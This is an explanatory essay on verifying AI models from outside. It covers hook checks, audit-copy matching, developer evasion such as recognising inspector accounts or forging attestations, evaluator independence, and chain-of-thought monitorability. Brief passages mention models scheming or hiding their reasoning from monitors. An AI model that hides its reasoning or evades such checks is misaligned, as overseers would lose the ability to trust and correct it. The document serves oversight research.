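Dumas built checks into nnterp for shapes, row sums and interventions, but a faulty hook can pass some of them. Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are 1, 2 and 10. The head's output is 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1. A hook that wrongly reported a weight of one third for every token would pass the row-sum check, because the weights still sum to 1. Recalculating the output from those weights would expose the error, since it gives about 4.3. The same method works for expert layers, where the experts' outputs, multiplied by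 their routing weights, must add up to the layer's output.

The intervention check exposes hooks that return copies the model doesn't use. For example, setting one expert's routing weight to zero should remove exactly that expert's contribution from the layer's output. The save-and-reload test described earlier can then show whether the set of hooks is complete.

### Three models that only looked clean

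A test may find no faults because the model has none or because the test isn't working. An inspector can tell which by planting a known fault and confirming that the test finds it, which is called a positive control. An audit from August 2026 shows why this check is needed.

In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether information leaks from later tokens to earlier ones. They ran each model on two texts that differed only in the last token, and recorded the first layer at which any earlier activation changed. In correct software, the change is exactly zero. As a positive control, they planted eight kinds of leak at three depths in each model, for 24 trials.

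On eight public models, the test found all 192 planted leaks and identified the correct layer each time. The usual way to check for leaks is to inspect the attention mask, the setting that stops tokens from attending to later ones. That method found none of the 192, and two of the models had no mask to inspect.

Three other models, from the Falcon-H1 family, also showed a change of zero at every layer. They would have counted as clean, except that the positive control scored 0 out of 24 on each. Kim and colleagues compared the models' outputs and found that, as loaded on their computers, the models gave exactly the same output for different inputs, so changing the last token couldn't affect anything. Their next-token scores still looked plausible.

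The researchers didn't find the cause, though the software had warned during loading that fast kernels were missing. They draw no conclusion about whether the Falcon models themselves are sound. In a later test, one of the three responded to its input and showed no leak, but the researchers couldn't plant faults in it, so they treat that result as provisional.

The same audit nearly missed a fault because its first tests were too short. Software for some recurrent layers processes text in chunks, and Kim and colleagues first used only 48 tokens, which fit inside a single chunk. When they used longer texts, two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, leaked information across chunk boundaries. Correcting a few lines of code removed the leak from both. Before the fix, the largest change in Nemotron-H, which uses 128-token chunks, was zero for a text of 128 tokens and 0.74 for one of 192. An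 inspector should therefore use prompts longer than any chunk or attention window in the model.

Two more models showed changes of about 0.00001. To test whether these were leaks, the researchers altered a later token's input by larger and larger amounts. A real leak should grow with the alteration, as it did in Zamba2. The changes in these two models did not grow, so the researchers attributed them to rounding.

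The fault in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H is in the fallback code that runs when fast kernels aren't installed. Nobody has tested whether the fast kernels share it. An audit copy run without the fast kernels could therefore have a fault that the deployed model lacks, even if their weights are identical. Testing only the copy would not show whether the deployed model has the fault too.

Outsiders couldn't run some models. Three needed special GPU kernels, one needed the owner's permission, and one came in a format that the standard software couldn't load. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should issue certificates with the test results, since they can always run their own models. But such a certificate depends on the developer's honesty. It would be better for the verifier to choose both the prompts and the planted faults, then watch the developer run the test.

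### Matching the copy to the deployed model

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note that outsiders can't confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. They examined the recommendation code that the social network X chose to publish and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The release also contains code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer uses. An auditor could easily waste time on this old code or draw false conclusions from it.

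For AI models, inspectors have three main methods:

| Method | What a match shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | The copy has the weights that the developer registered | Which weights the servers load |
| Attested hardware | A particular server loaded approved software and weights | Servers outside the scheme, and hardware that someone has tampered with |
| Output comparison | The service's replies are consistent with the copy's | Rare differences, and special treatment for inspectors |

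If a developer deposits a hash of a model's weights file when it releases the model, an inspector can later confirm that the audit copy has the same weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string.

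Hashes can't measure how similar two files are. Saving the same weights in a different order changes the hash just as much as retraining the model does. A rule that relies on hashes would need to specify the file format, and it should also cover the adapter, the rounding rules and the software version. Even then, the developer could serve a different file from the one it deposited.

Attested hardware can help an inspector verify which model a server is running. When the server starts, its chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with a secret key stored on the chip. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If the approved software also hashes the model's weights before using them, the inspector has evidence of which model is running.

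In August 2026, Google DeepMind piloted a related set-up with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organizations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected computing environment. Evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. This stops a developer from preparing for the questions, but it doesn't show that the tested model is the one customers use. The servers that answer customers would also need to produce attestations to show that.

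The owner of the hardware can also defeat its protections. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD servers and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if it owns the data centre.

Checking that the scheme covers every server is simpler. Inspectors would have to ask the developer for a list of servers and also sample the service through ordinary accounts. If a developer answered 1% of requests on servers outside the scheme, 300 random requests would all return valid attestations only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

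Output comparison needs no special hardware. The inspector sends the same prompts to the copy and to the service many times and compares the replies. Suppose the copy answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the substitution, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the inspector needs about 190 replies to that question. If the inspector uses many prompts, each one needs fewer replies.

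*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied this idea to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave replies detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught deliberate changes 77% of the time.

Inspectors can do much better if the developer shares the random seed, the number that determines how the software picks among likely tokens. With the same seed, the copy should pick the same tokens as the service, except where harmless rounding differences change the choice. *DiFR* (2025) reports that comparing the two detects weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or within two tokens if the service also shares compressed activations.

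An inspector who compares outputs will still miss a change that affects one prompt in a million. The developer could also recognise the inspector's account and send its requests to the approved model, as Volkswagen's cars recognised the emissions test. To prevent this, the inspector can pick conversations at random from the service's records and have the copy of the approved model score the recorded tokens. The developer would have answered those users before knowing which conversations the inspector would pick.

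### The access developers have given so far

The widest outside assessment so far is the pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and see the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements.

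METR admits that it did not design the pilot for robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left without the public finding out. Companies could also have METR remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

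Some reviews rely heavily on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reading a developer's explanations is useful, but it doesn't test whether a hook returns the right value.

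In October, Anthropic went further, announcing employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has six researchers, who receive company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few set categories, including information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

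METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. An architecture audit would probably run into the same problem, because its evidence is what the company wants to protect.

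In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman quote two developers on what information they would share. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architecture information that is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it may grant access to raw chains of thought to help outsiders estimate the upper limit of a model's hidden capabilities, if the access is proportionate to a specific goal. Both statements leave the final decision to the developer.

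### Comparing the possible verifiers

The table compares seven possible verifiers. Except in the last row, "access" means access to a closed model.

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who report wrongdoing | Everything their job covers | Very high | Low, since the company employs them | None, but the law can protect them |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | High | Mixed, since the developer lets them in | None so far |
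| Outside evaluators such as METR | Whatever each agreement allows | High, but few people | Mixed | None |
| Licensed verification organizations | Whatever the licensing law grants | Untested | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Could withhold a certificate |
| Government institutes | Usually voluntary | High at the best ones | High | Usually none |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Growing, with outside help | High | Fines and restrictions |
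| The public, for open-weight models | The weights, but often not the training data | Varies | High | None |

The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

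METR also depends somewhat on companies for its work. According to its website, they give it model access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. On the other hand, METR disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had redacted and how much METR itself had deferred to companies in the pilot, which is some evidence of independence. METR's lack of authority is the more serious objection, because even a fully independent evaluator can't inspect a model after the developer withdraws access.

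Embedded evaluators have a large advantage in checking compliance with a rule about architecture, because they can see a model's design before the developer finishes training it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can also follow the decisions behind a model and speak to employees directly. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators may see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

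Verifiers can find some problems without special access. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). They found substantive new concerns that affected how far the argument applied. An outsider can likewise review a developer's claim that a new architecture is easy to monitor, provided the developer publishes its reasoning.

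Davies and Bearman recommend that either embedded evaluators or an Independent Verification Organization repeat their audit of developers' disclosures with deeper access. A government could license private organizations of this kind and withdraw a licence for careless work. If developers could choose and pay their own verifier, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a common fee. Illinois will need to deal with the same incentive in its annual audits.

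Government institutes get no income from developers, but most rely on them for access. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute, including for research on monitoring chains of thought. The partnership is voluntary, and the institute has no general legal power to demand the same from other developers.

The EU AI Office does have that power. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office still needs people who can use this access well, and METR is among those giving it technical assistance. Several verifiers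 in the table may therefore draw on the same small group of experts.

No single verifier does well on every criterion. The most promising combination is a public authority that has a legal right of access and appoints skilled evaluators to use it. Evaluators would keep their access even if their findings displeased the developer. Reports from the developer's staff would still matter, because evaluators can miss a model or server that nobody tells them about.

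### Checking a design without seeing it

Redwood Research thinks a verifier could check a reported opaque serial depth by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the architecture. For example, the verifier could ask several engineers separately whether any covered model runs its layers more than once, whether the report leaves out any capable model, and whether they agree with the published depth. None of them would have to reveal the number of layers. To deceive the verifier, the company would need the engineers to lie consistently, and any of them might later report it.

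Interviewing employees works better when more of them know the truth. If 20 employees could expose a false figure and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With only three employees, it falls to 27%. The real chances aren't independent, since a single dismissal could frighten everyone. Interviews are also poor at catching honest mistakes, because every engineer may rely on the same wrong calculation.

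Existing whistleblower protection may not cover employees who report to a private verifier. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only designs architectures might fall outside it. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but doesn't list private verifiers. A drafter who adopts Redwood's idea should protect everyone who knows the relevant facts and name the verifier as a permitted recipient of reports.

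A developer could also let a verifier run Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program for calculating depth on its model code, either in a secure room or in a protected environment like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot. The verifier would take away only the final number. This would catch arithmetic mistakes that interviews miss, but the verifier would still need evidence that the code belongs to the model in use.

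Interviews cannot replace tests of monitorability, because an employee can confirm how a model is built but may not know how well it can hide its reasoning. Redwood wants outside experts to see the unredacted results of a company's tests, run their own, and publish their findings.

### What verifiers can establish today

The table shows how much a verifier could establish with current methods.

| Claim | Who can verify it now |
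|---|---|
| An open-weight model's hooks exist and return true values | Anyone who can load the model |
| An open-weight model has a certain depth, under an agreed method | Anyone with the code and the skill |
| A closed model's audit copy has working hooks | A verifier with the developer's help |
| The audit copy matches the deployed model | A verifier with the developer's help, and only with some remaining doubt |
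| A closed model has the reported depth | A verifier with the developer's help, through interviews or the code |
| A model's written reasoning leaves out nothing important | Nobody |
| A developer has no other capable model | Nobody |

A law can require developers to help verifiers, as the EU's does, but a verifier still has to trust some of what the developer supplies. That trust is safest when the verifier chooses what to sample, because the developer would then have to falsify everything to be sure of hiding one problem.

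Unreleased models are harder to check because a verifier may not know they exist. METR's pilot covered internal models, but the companies provided them. A verifier could look for missing models by comparing the developer's computing capacity with its declared use. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If its records account for 800 million, the other 76 million might be idle time, repairs or small experiments. But they would also be enough for a secret training run on 20,000 chips for 90 days, which takes about 43 million chip-hours. Only very complete records could rule that out, and even then a developer could rent computing capacity elsewhere under another name.

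The EU also has less power to inspect models before release. The AI Act applies mainly to models already on the European market and generally exempts earlier research and development. If a company keeps a model internal, the only verifier in the table that can already demand access may therefore be unable to inspect it. A legislature that wants to cover internal prototypes, as Redwood proposes, would have to include them explicitly.

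A foreign developer that sells in a regulated market has to follow that market's rules. If it publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, inspectors anywhere can also test the released model. But neither market rules nor published weights give inspectors access to a model that a foreign company trains and uses only at home. Inspectors would need that company's government to cooperate, perhaps through an agreement like the one in *Plan A*.
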